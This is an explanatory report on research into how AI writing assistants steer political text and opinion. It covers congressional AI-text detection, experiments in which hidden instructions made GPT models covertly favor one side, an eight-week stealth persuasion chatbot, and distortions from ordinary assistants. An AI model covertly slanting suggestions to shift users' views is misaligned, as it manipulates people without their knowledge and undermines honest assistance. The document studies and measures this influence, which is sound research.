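**Staggered adoption.** Offices often start using an assistant at different times. Suppose texts from offices that adopt it in January rise from 50 to 58 on a scale of support for some policy, while texts from offices that haven't adopted it yet rise from 52 to 55. The estimate of steering is 8 − 3, or 5 points, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

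The House's adoption of Copilot shows how that can fail. Offices could sign up from January 2026, according to The Washington Post, but signing up was voluntary. An office might have signed up because it had just hired a communications director who also wanted a new message. Offices were also supposed to have a written AI policy first, and drawing one up could change how staff write. Some offices already used ChatGPT or Claude, so for them the comparison would be between chatbots. House officials could have avoided most of these problems by giving offices access in random order.

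An employer might cancel its contract with one AI company and move everyone to another company's assistant on the same day. Individual users don't choose the switch, which removes much of the selection. Researchers could compare the switched users' texts with those of people who had used the new assistant all along, assuming that the employer changed nothing else that day and that staff did not keep using the old assistant on their phones. Even then, the comparison would measure only the difference between the two assistants' influence, so if both push users 10 points in the same direction, the estimate will be zero.

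Companies sometimes replace the model behind a product overnight, on a known date. Texts from just before and just after the update should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden change in their substance would suggest that the new model caused it. Texts by people who don't use the product can show whether the news changed at the same time. This comparison fails if the company introduces the model gradually, or if publicity about the update attracts new kinds of users. Like a change of vendor, it can only show how two assistants differ, not how writing with an assistant differs from writing without one.

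**An outage** can provide an unaided baseline, because some people have to write without the assistant when it goes down for a few hours. Suppose people normally write 40 percent of their letters with the assistant, and the average score of all letters falls from 70 to 68 during an outage. If nothing else changed and nobody had any AI help, the assistant steered assisted letters by an average of 2 / 0.4, or 5 points.

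But many users would open another chatbot or wait until the service returned. The letters they still sent during the outage would be the urgent ones, which may differ in substance from the rest. Outages are also short, so each provides few letters. If scores have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 50 letters has a standard error of 25 / √50, or about 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce a 2-point fall. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 625 letters, which probably means combining many outages.

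### Detecting AI text in bulk

All these designs depend on knowing who used an assistant, or at least how many people did. When researchers have access only to the published texts, they can estimate this with an AI-text detector. Developers train the detector on examples of human and AI writing so that it learns which features distinguish them. It then scores new texts and labels those above a cutoff as AI-written.

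*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector simple enough to inspect. It gives each word and pair of words a weight, positive if typical of AI and negative if typical of people, then adds up the weights in a text and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. The researchers trained one version on British parliamentary statements and another on Swedish motions, using texts from before modern chatbots and AI versions written from summaries of those texts.

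They then applied it to newer texts, first to each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph, flagging a text if any paragraph looked AI-written. The earlier period in the table ended before ChatGPT's release, so the flags from that period are almost certainly false alarms.

| Texts | Period | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
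| UK statements | 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

False alarms are too rare to explain the increases, and researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for them. Whether researchers count paragraphs or whole texts matters more. AI use in the UK looks about seven times as common when counted by paragraph, partly because people mix AI passages with their own. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found no text that disclosed AI use.

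Detectors vary widely in quality. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that only one of the tools tested, the commercial detector Pangram, could keep false alarms at or below 0.5 percent of human texts without losing accuracy. BFI's 2025 research brief on the paper, which has the same title, reports that open-source detectors mislabeled up to 78 percent of human text.

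Even an accurate AI-text detector can distort a study of steering. If people rewrite an AI draft thoroughly, the detector may label their text human, while those who sign the draft unchanged stay in the AI group. The AI group will then contain too many people who deferred to the assistant, and the human group will contain some whose ideas came from the assistant.

### AI text in the Congressional Record

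In the 2026 blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker looked for AI's influence on the politics and quantity of what Congress writes. He ran the AI detector Pangram on the entire Congressional Record and every bill introduced during the Congresses that began in 2023 and 2025. Pangram labeled 25 percent of the Record's documents from the most recent three months as AI-generated.

The average combines very different rates for different kinds of text. AI had largely written about 26 percent of extensions of remarks, the part of the Record where members insert congratulations, tributes and commentary they never delivered aloud, and about 3 percent of floor speeches. Including texts with only some AI writing nearly doubled the apparent use of AI. Most tributes were written either entirely by AI or entirely by humans.

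A different detector gave a higher figure for floor speeches. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, labeled 8.4 percent of floor remarks over 100 words as likely AI in 2025, and 12.2 percent in 2026 up to mid-August. Gillham founded Originality.ai, the company that makes the detector. The two analyses also covered different periods and used different criteria for labeling text as AI, so neither figure alone is a reliable rate of AI use in Congress.

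Decker scored the substance of the texts by having Claude rate how liberal or conservative each one was on economic issues, social issues, spending, the scope of the federal government and partisanship. This cost about $30. The ratings correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, and Claude could identify a speaker's party from a speech's text.

AI-written speeches and remarks were more socially progressive than human-written ones in both parties, even after Decker controlled for the member's ideology. The difference was about 30 percent of the gap between the parties on social issues, though AI may not have caused all of it.

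The difference was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions, many of which honor someone or express an opinion instead of making law. Decker found no such effect in substantive bills. Members who used AI also did not introduce more bills, once the analysis accounted for their past productivity.

Selection could explain the 30 percent difference in speeches and remarks. Controlling for a member's ideology addresses the possibility that progressive members use AI more, but not that each member uses it more for some tasks than others. Suppose a member puts out 100 tributes to community groups and 100 policy speeches, and the tributes score 60 for social progressiveness and the speeches 40, whoever writes them. If AI writes 80 of the tributes and 20 of the speeches, its texts will average 56 and the human ones 44, a 12-point difference even though using AI didn't change any text's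 score.

Copilot's refusal to criticize parties or politicians may add to this sorting, because House staff who encounter it may write the partisan material themselves and use the assistant for milder work.

Claude's scores may also reflect an AI-written text's vocabulary and tone more than its position. Correctly identifying the parties does not rule this out, because that test does not compare human and AI versions of the same position. A researcher could have a model reword human speeches, ask people to confirm that the positions had not changed, and check whether Claude's ratings still changed. Decker suspects that style and selection both contribute, because AI companies' models write in a "woker" style and staff choose which remarks and resolutions to give them.

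Decker also tested whether aides take AI use with them when they change offices, an idea inspired by Kao and Ji. Decker originally reported that they do, but later withdrew the result because the analysis had not removed the general rise in AI use. The post's introduction still includes the claim. If AI's share of text doubles everywhere in a year, it will also double in offices that have just hired someone, and the new aide will seem to have caused the increase. The τ term in the mover equation is there to prevent this mistake. After correcting the analysis, Decker found no evidence that aides bring AI use with them.

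Decker calls the work a "first pass" at a future paper and asks readers for corrections. The 30 percent figure is best read as a difference between texts rather than an estimate of steering until someone compares AI and human texts of the same kind, by the same members and on similar occasions.

Decker's more reassuring conclusion, that AI does not seem to be influencing legislation, also calls for caution. Charlotte Lee, who helped design software for the House's legislative lawyers, said in remarks reported by The Next Web that those lawyers cannot use commercially available AI. Pangram may therefore classify a bill as human-written when the lawyers have redrafted a member's chatbot text. Both groups in Decker's comparison would then include bills first drafted with AI, which could hide a difference between them even if the chatbots had changed the policy.

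## Experiments with slanted assistants

Decker's data could not show whether AI made congressional speeches more progressive or whether staff gave it the more progressive speeches to write. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who writes with an assistant. Random assignment doesn't depend on people's politics, workload or fondness for chatbots, so large groups will be alike on average in these respects. The unaided group's average score then estimates what the assisted group would have scored without the assistant, and the difference between the groups' averages is the average steering.

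Random assignment addresses selection bias, but a small effect can still be hard to detect when people's opinions vary widely. An assistant might also push some users up the scale and others down, so that the shifts cancel. Researchers have therefore often used slanted assistants, which they instruct to favor one side of an issue. They then know which direction of shift to look for, and a strong instruction should make the shift larger. If two assistants slanted in opposite directions each move their users by 5 points, the two groups end up 10 points apart. That is twice the shift from one assistant alone, and detecting it takes about a quarter as many people.

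An experiment with a slanted assistant shows how far an assistant can move its users when someone designs it to, but does not estimate how much the chatbots in congressional offices influence their users now. Bhat and colleagues, who traced topics through the logs of the 2023 social media experiment, call an openly opinionated assistant an "analytic extreme" that is useful because it makes the process easier to see.

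### Writing about social media

Earlier studies suggested that a biased assistant could change what people wrote in restaurant and movie reviews. Jakesch and colleagues were the first to test whether one could change what people wrote and thought about a public issue. They recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone saw a mock Reddit discussion page and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this question because it mattered politically but few people had entrenched views on it. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favored social media, and 491 to write with one that criticized it.

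The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. About a second and a half after a writer stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key. To create the slant, the software added a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a writer argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 continued in that direction, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. The figure fell to 62 percent when the model was only finishing a sentence the writer had begun.

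The 500 independent judges labeled 9,223 sentences from the finished posts. Among people who wrote alone, 38 percent of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28 percent that it is good. People with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good (95 percent interval 1.83 to 2.30), and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, which normally gives odds ratios. If they are odds ratios, about 44 percent of sentences were favorable with the favorable assistant, compared with 28 percent unaided, and about 55 percent were critical with the critical assistant, compared with 38 percent unaided.

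The researchers also scored each post from −1 (wholly critical) to 1 (wholly favorable). Each assistant moved its group's average score by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Attitudes in the later survey shifted less than the posts had. In the unaided group, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The favorable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half as far as they moved the posts. Part of that gap may arise because the survey score rests on one answer while a post's score averages several sentences, and the same shift looks smaller on a noisier measure. But many participants probably wrote posts that leaned further than the opinion they reported afterwards.

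Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose assistant shared their view disagreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced." Among those whose assistant opposed their view, 30 percent disagreed and more than half agreed. About 34 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

These figures may overstate how unaware people were, because one question covered two things. A participant could find every suggestion reasonable, notice that they all favored the same side, and still answer yes. It is also uncertain which participants had agreed with their assistant before the task. Jakesch and colleagues asked about prior opinions only afterwards, in case people felt bound by answers they had given beforehand. By then the assistants had shifted participants' recollections of those opinions by 14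 percent of a standard deviation, so some people whose views an assistant had changed would be counted as having already agreed with it.

### Five more issues and a fixed list

Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman, followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The researchers preregistered both experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not choose a flattering analysis later.

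In the first experiment, as Dolan describes it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing and then wrote without an assistant. Everyone later answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to disguise the purpose.

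Answers ran from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure." Dolan and Science News both report that people who had written with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. That is a large shift, since only two points separate "not sure" from a firm yes. The fixed list had a weaker effect than the assistant.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and randomly assigned each of its 1,097 participants one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned conservative on some issues and liberal on others. When one participant began an essay with "In my view," the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward its position from the opinions they had reported weeks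 earlier, while people who wrote unaided did not. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports in its abstract that the opinions in the essays moved in the same direction.

The second Williams-Ceci experiment also makes up for a weakness of the first, in which the assistant pushed only one way. If writing with any assistant made people more favorable to their topic, that would have looked like an effect of the slant. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely because its suggestions did not all lean the same way politically. The social media experiment rules it out because its two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

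The roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted no suggested words still ended up more favorable to testing than the unaided group. These participants were self-selected, but selection is more likely to have hidden part of the effect than to have created it. People who reject arguments for testing are probably more opposed to testing than average, and Jakesch and colleagues found that participants who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Selection alone should therefore have made this group less favorable to testing than the unaided group.

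### Why warnings may fail

Williams-Ceci's team expected people to resist the influence if they knew about the bias. In the second experiment, the team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others just afterward. Neither warning reduced the attitude shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue with people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their minds. Reading beforehand that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively reduced attitude change by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which side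 the model would argue made no significant further difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports reductions of 23 and 28 percent when people were told that a chatbot was biased against their party. The chatbot in that experiment was correcting misconceptions, so the warning made those corrections less effective.

One possible reason for the contrast is that people can recognize a chatbot that argues as an opponent and, if warned, prepare to answer it, whereas a drafting assistant suggests the next words of the writer's own sentence. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly judged each suggestion by whether they agreed with it. Even a writer who knows the assistant is biased may well agree with a sentence about wrongful executions, because the sentence is true. The bias lies in which true sentences the assistant offers, and a warning does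 not tell the writer which ones the assistant left out.

The wording of the warning may also matter. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, but Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A person who expects mistakes will check facts, but this does little to guard against a one-sided selection of accurate facts.

Low statistical power could also partly explain the failure. Suppose the researchers had divided the 1,097 people equally among four groups (unaided, assisted, warned before and told after), and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If a warning removed half of a 0.45-point shift, the experiment would find a significant reduction only about 60 percent of the time. Comparing people with their own earlier answers would raise that chance. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, with 1,216 people in three groups, barely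 detected the benefit of its warnings. The evidence from co-writing therefore rules out relying on a warning as the main safeguard, but it doesn't prove that warnings do nothing.

Other evidence also suggests awareness may not be enough. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Republicans and Democrats discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants who recognized the bias moved about as much as those who did not, though the researchers did not randomize who recognized it. With ordinary assistants, Röttger and colleagues found that writers still preferred AI-assisted text after learning how it distorted readers' impressions of them. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside each biased suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

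### How co-writing might change a mind

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three explanations from psychology for how people may persuade themselves by writing. In cognitive dissonance, someone who has written that testing is fair may feel uncomfortable holding the opposite view and change it to match. According to self-perception theory, she may instead have no firm view and infer one from what she has just written. In biased scanning, she looks for reasons in favor of testing as she writes, and the ones she thinks of are still the easiest to recall when she gives her opinion in the survey.

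People who read the fixed list of the model's arguments changed their views less than people who wrote with the assistant. Seeing arguments they had not considered therefore does not fully explain the assistant's influence, according to the earlier abstract. The later abstract attributes part of the influence to assistants leading people to put biased views into their own writing.

The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Unlike a list, an assistant offers each argument when the writer has paused, fits it to the sentence on the screen, and may repeat it several times, as well as getting the writer to write it down. The timing, fit, or repetition could make an argument more persuasive even to someone who wrote nothing. A better test would show some participants a replay of another person's session, with the suggestions appearing at the same moments, and ask only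 for their opinion at the end. If their opinions changed less than those of the people who had done the writing, writing would be the most likely cause of the difference.

The results from people who accepted no suggestions are evidence against self-persuasion only if those people also kept the suggested ideas out of their essays. Researchers could check whether their essays had shifted toward the assistant's side. If their attitudes shifted but their essays did not, exposure to the arguments would explain the change in attitudes better than self-persuasion would.

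Jakesch and colleagues offer further evidence against gradual persuasion by argument. The assisted groups' posts differed from the unaided group's from the first sentence, and the gap stayed about the same throughout. If the arguments had persuaded people gradually, one might expect the gap to have grown. But the posts don't show what people believed as they wrote. A participant's text could follow the suggestions from the start while her opinion changed later or not at all.

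Convenience could also explain much of what people wrote. A suggestion on the screen works like a default, the option people get if they make no effort to choose another. In the social media experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 on the −1 to 1 scale, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. This fits the idea that people in a hurry accept what is suggested. However, accepting suggestions saves typing, so people who accepted many would finish quickly even if they had considered each one carefully.

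Defaults are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who took four to six minutes had enough time to write five sentences of their own but still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. Most importantly, convenience alone would change the text but not people's opinions, and the survey answers moved too, so something else must have been involved. Self-persuasion is a natural candidate, in which people accept a sentence because it is easy, then come to believe it because they have put it in their own post.

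People may also have deferred to the assistant as an authority. Of those whose assistant shared their view, 84 percent called it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those it contradicted said it was not knowledgeable. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. None of the experiments can show how much each of these processes contributed, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that hers were not designed to.

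### From a paid task to a signed letter

Most assistants will push less consistently than one that argues a single side in 86 percent of its sentences. But participants used the assistant once, while a legislative aide might use the same one every day. Repeated use could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to discount the suggestions. The co-writing experiments tested neither possibility.

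Social media was a favorable topic for finding an effect, because many people have mixed feelings about it. Fisher and colleagues also used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage and a 1900 wildlife law, in one part of their experiment. In another, participants acted as mayors and divided a city budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final one. Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and added 5.5 percent for veterans. People will therefore change positions that touch on their party's priorities, at least when the budget is hypothetical.

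The death penalty and felon voting rights are a harder test because many Americans have long-standing opinions on them. The shift in Williams-Ceci's second experiment shows that the effect extends beyond social media, but an average across four issues could combine a weak effect on the death penalty with a strong one on fracking.

The low stakes probably made people less careful. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and nobody would ask them to defend their posts. A senator who expects questions about a letter has reason to read the draft closely, but an aide writing the day's fortieth reply to a constituent works under conditions much like those of the experiment. The results are therefore a better guide to constituent mail than to a speech that a member's reputation depends on.

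Participants might also have guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most participants also denied that it had influenced them, which would be odd if they were trying to confirm that it had. Williams-Ceci's team also guarded against this with the unrelated survey questions and the weeks between the two measurements. A wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the result.

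### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most important challenge to these findings comes from an experiment on covert influence in everyday chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited the argument to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions, and the researchers assigned 632 of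 them to finish with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. That conversation was part of a final survey, which about 81 percent of participants answered.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot would shift it by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 that includes zero.

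The table compares the attitude shifts from these experiments, in standard deviations and in points on a five-point scale where the sources give them.

| Source | What participants did | Standard deviations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote one post with a slanted assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 | – |
| Dolan, on Williams-Ceci's first experiment | Wrote one essay with a slanted assistant | – | almost 0.5 |
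| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Velez and colleagues | Used a covertly slanted chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.05 |

Writing one essay with a slanted assistant shifted people's views about as much as an open attempt to persuade them, and roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument. The studies used different issues, participants and survey questions, so the match between the first two effects is only approximate, but those differences cannot easily explain a tenfold gap.

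Much of the gap reflects how seldom the covert chatbot argued its assigned side. Its users had about 65 conversations each, and it raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of them. After five weeks, two-thirds of the users had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. On average, the chatbot argued its side in 1.2 conversations per person.

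To allow for this, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received at least one such argument because of the instructions. That increase was 51 percentage points, so the adjusted effect is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07. The calculation assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never received an argument. The adjusted effect is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert arguments were also brief. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. The models were able to persuade people, since in a test before launch a single conversation with either of the two models in the service moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation.

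In co-writing, the person has already chosen the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening or risk an awkward change of topic. In the social media experiment, suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. Writers also have to decide what to do with each suggestion and then write about the same question, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about job hunting can read past a remark on basic income and forget it.

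Velez and colleagues are probably right that a company could not easily change the general public's views by slipping arguments into unrelated chats. They cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which found that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But nearly every letter, speech and bill written in a congressional office touches on these subjects, so the rarity of political conversations among ordinary users gives much less protection to people whose job is to write about politics.

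The covert chatbot also had drawbacks for anyone who might deploy it. Its users were slightly more likely than the unaffected group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The co-writing experiments don't allow the same comparison because their unaided groups had no assistant to rate.

### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and Williams-Ceci measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, so their experiments do not show whether the shifts lasted. The best available clue is a trial that Velez and colleagues ran on their service before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised its effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The favorable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, then stayed between 0.06 and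 0.08 for several more weeks. After about nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero.

If the shift in Williams-Ceci's first experiment faded at the same rate, it would fall from almost half a point to about a quarter of a point after three weeks and less than a tenth after nine. It might fade more slowly, because people tend to remember and defend positions they have written down, especially under their own name, or faster, if the survey mainly picked up reasons that were still fresh in participants' minds. Testing this would require surveying the same writers again weeks later and comparing them with the unaided group, in case everyone's views had changed in the meantime.

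How long an attitude shift lasts matters less for endorsed text than for private opinion. A voter who uses a slanted assistant to write to her representative may return to her old view within two months, but by then the office has counted her letter.

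## Experiments with ordinary assistants

An ordinary assistant is one that people use as its developer released it, with no instruction to favor a side. Most writers who turn to a chatbot for a letter or an essay use this kind.

Training could make an ordinary assistant steer its users even if nobody designed it to. Developers adjust their models toward answers that human raters prefer, and Röttger and colleagues suspect that raters prefer text that sounds well informed, confident or upbeat. A model that learned these habits would write confidently even for a hesitant user. Unlike with a slanted assistant, researchers cannot tell in advance which way an ordinary one will push, so they have to measure many qualities of a text or guess which ones will matter.

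### Two versions of one opinion

In June and July 2025, Röttger and colleagues recruited 1,501 British adults as writers, aiming to match the national mix of age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. The researchers took the issues from real conversations with chatbots and included equal numbers of clearly left-wing and clearly right-wing propositions.

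For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from just one of these three inputs. If it received the rating or the bullet points, it was told to write 100 to 150 words. If it received the full paragraph, it was told either to "rewrite" or to "improve" the text without changing the length.

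The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. Every writer worked once with each model and once with each kind of input, in random combinations, so differences between writers cannot explain differences in results between the kinds of input.

Writers then edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, with the option of a tie.

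Another 10,017 people each read ten paragraphs and rated them on 29 attributes, without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. They rated twenty of the attributes, such as the writer's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. For others, they guessed facts about the writer, such as income, education and gender. On average, ten readers rated each paragraph.

Writers edited the AI's paragraph in 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. The researchers had planned to analyze how much text writers changed, but edits were so rare and small that they instead analyzed whether writers changed anything.

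Readers rated the same people as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100, when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs. The writers also seemed more competent and more positive, and readers more often took them to be white, well educated and well off. The distortions were consistent across the three models, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one company's product.

Extremity here means distance from the middle of the scale. A supporter who seems to be at 74.5 instead of 70 appears 4.5 points more extreme, and so does an opponent who seems to be at 25.5 instead of 30. These two shifts would cancel out in an average of support.

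### What the model had to work with

The distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model received only the rating, 10.2 when it received the bullet points, and 6.0 or 4.8, depending on the instruction, when it received the full paragraph.

Giving the model bullet points instead of only a rating reduced the distortion by just 0.3 points, which is surprisingly little. With only a rating, such as 80 for a proposition, the model has to invent every reason, whereas with bullet points it can use the writer's own. If invented reasons were the main source of the distortion, the bullet points should have reduced it much more. Most of it therefore seems to come from how the model turns reasons into prose, so a person who gives an assistant careful notes may still get a draft that makes her sound surer than she is.

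These averages do not show how well the drafts preserved the writers' reasons, because readers judged each paragraph separately and could not tell when the AI had replaced an argument about cost with one about fairness. The topic shift may have been much larger when the model had only a rating to work from. The averages also include impressions such as clarity, which reflect a text's polish more than its substance.

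Some of the rise in perceived extremity may come from clearer prose rather than from a shift in the views expressed. Readers who found a writer clear also tended to find the writer extreme (a correlation of 0.52), and the correlation between perceived confidence and extremity was slightly stronger (0.60). For a letter to a legislator, the impression is arguably what counts, because the legislator's staff will read the letter much as these readers did.

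Steering also depends on which texts people endorse, and these writers did not prefer every AI draft. If everyone who did not prefer the AI's version had sent their own paragraph, and the drafts they passed over were about as distorted as the rest, extremity would have risen by 0.63 × 4.5, or about 2.8 points, across all the texts sent. This probably underestimates the rise in ordinary use, where few people have a finished paragraph of their own to fall back on, because people often use an assistant to avoid writing one.

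Fatigue among the readers does not explain the results. When the researchers used only the first paragraph that each reader rated, every distortion kept its direction. A bigger limitation is that the writers had little at stake. Nobody would hold them to what these paragraphs said, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when a misstatement could have consequences for them.

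### Effects on readers

Two further experiments examined whether the distortions affect what readers do and think. Both used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first study. Each pair contained a writer's own paragraph and an AI-assisted one based on the same writer's bullet points. The researchers left out pairs in which the writer had preferred their own version, then chose the 200 pairs with the largest average distortion and the 200 with the smallest.

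To measure trust, they had 802 readers play a game for money. A reader saw a paragraph, received 20 pence, and decided how much of it to give to the author. The instructions explained that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. A reader who gave more was therefore betting on the honesty of a stranger known only from one paragraph. (No author was really deciding. The researchers paid back one and a half times whatever each reader had given.)

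To measure persuasion, the researchers asked 7,996 other readers for their opinions on five propositions before and after reading a paragraph for each. One of the five paragraphs was on an irrelevant topic, such as coral reefs or lighthouses, to show how much answers change just because people answer twice.

Where the distortion was large, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more than the unassisted ones, and the AI-assisted text persuaded them more. The distortions are differences on a questionnaire, but they go along with changes in how readers treat the writer and the writer's cause.

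The experiments do not show that the AI behaved differently in the high-distortion pairs. The researchers sorted pairs by the gap between the two paragraphs, which can be wide because the person wrote badly. If an assistant produced equally polished text for everyone, the measured distortion would be greatest for clumsy writers, whose own paragraphs readers would trust and believe least. AI text would then have a larger advantage in those pairs even if all the AI paragraphs were equally persuasive. Comparing the AI paragraphs from the two sets with each other, after matching them on proposition and position, would help separate these explanations.

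### What approval is worth

The writers in the first study left most drafts unchanged, even though they could edit them and were told to keep editing until the text reflected their opinion. Yet companies and employers often rely on users to catch an assistant's mistakes, on the assumption that a person who has read a draft, could have changed it and chose to send it means what it says.

Approval of an unedited draft is evidence that the draft is faithful only to the extent that writers treat faithful and unfaithful drafts differently, and that evidence may be weak. If half of all drafts were faithful, and writers edited 16 percent of the faithful ones and 30 percent of the unfaithful ones, they would edit 23 percent overall, as in the experiment. Of every 100 drafts, they would leave 77 unedited, of which 42 would be faithful. Learning that a writer had approved a draft without changes would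 therefore raise the probability that it was faithful from 50 percent to only 55 percent.

They may not, for several reasons. Accepting text is easy, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed kept suggestions they roughly agreed with. A writer may also approve a draft because they expect it to work well on its readers, and the trust and persuasion results suggest that this expectation is reasonable. People can also fail to notice that a statement isn't theirs.

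Psychologists call this last failure choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, repeated the trick during a Swedish election campaign, using issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered replies.

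The effect also occurs with AI-written text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and said it was the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information."

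A drafting assistant does not usually conceal its changes in this way, and people probably know their own opinions better than they remember which of two unfamiliar answers they picked. People can also notice a change without objecting to it. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40 percent showed some sign of awareness during the study.

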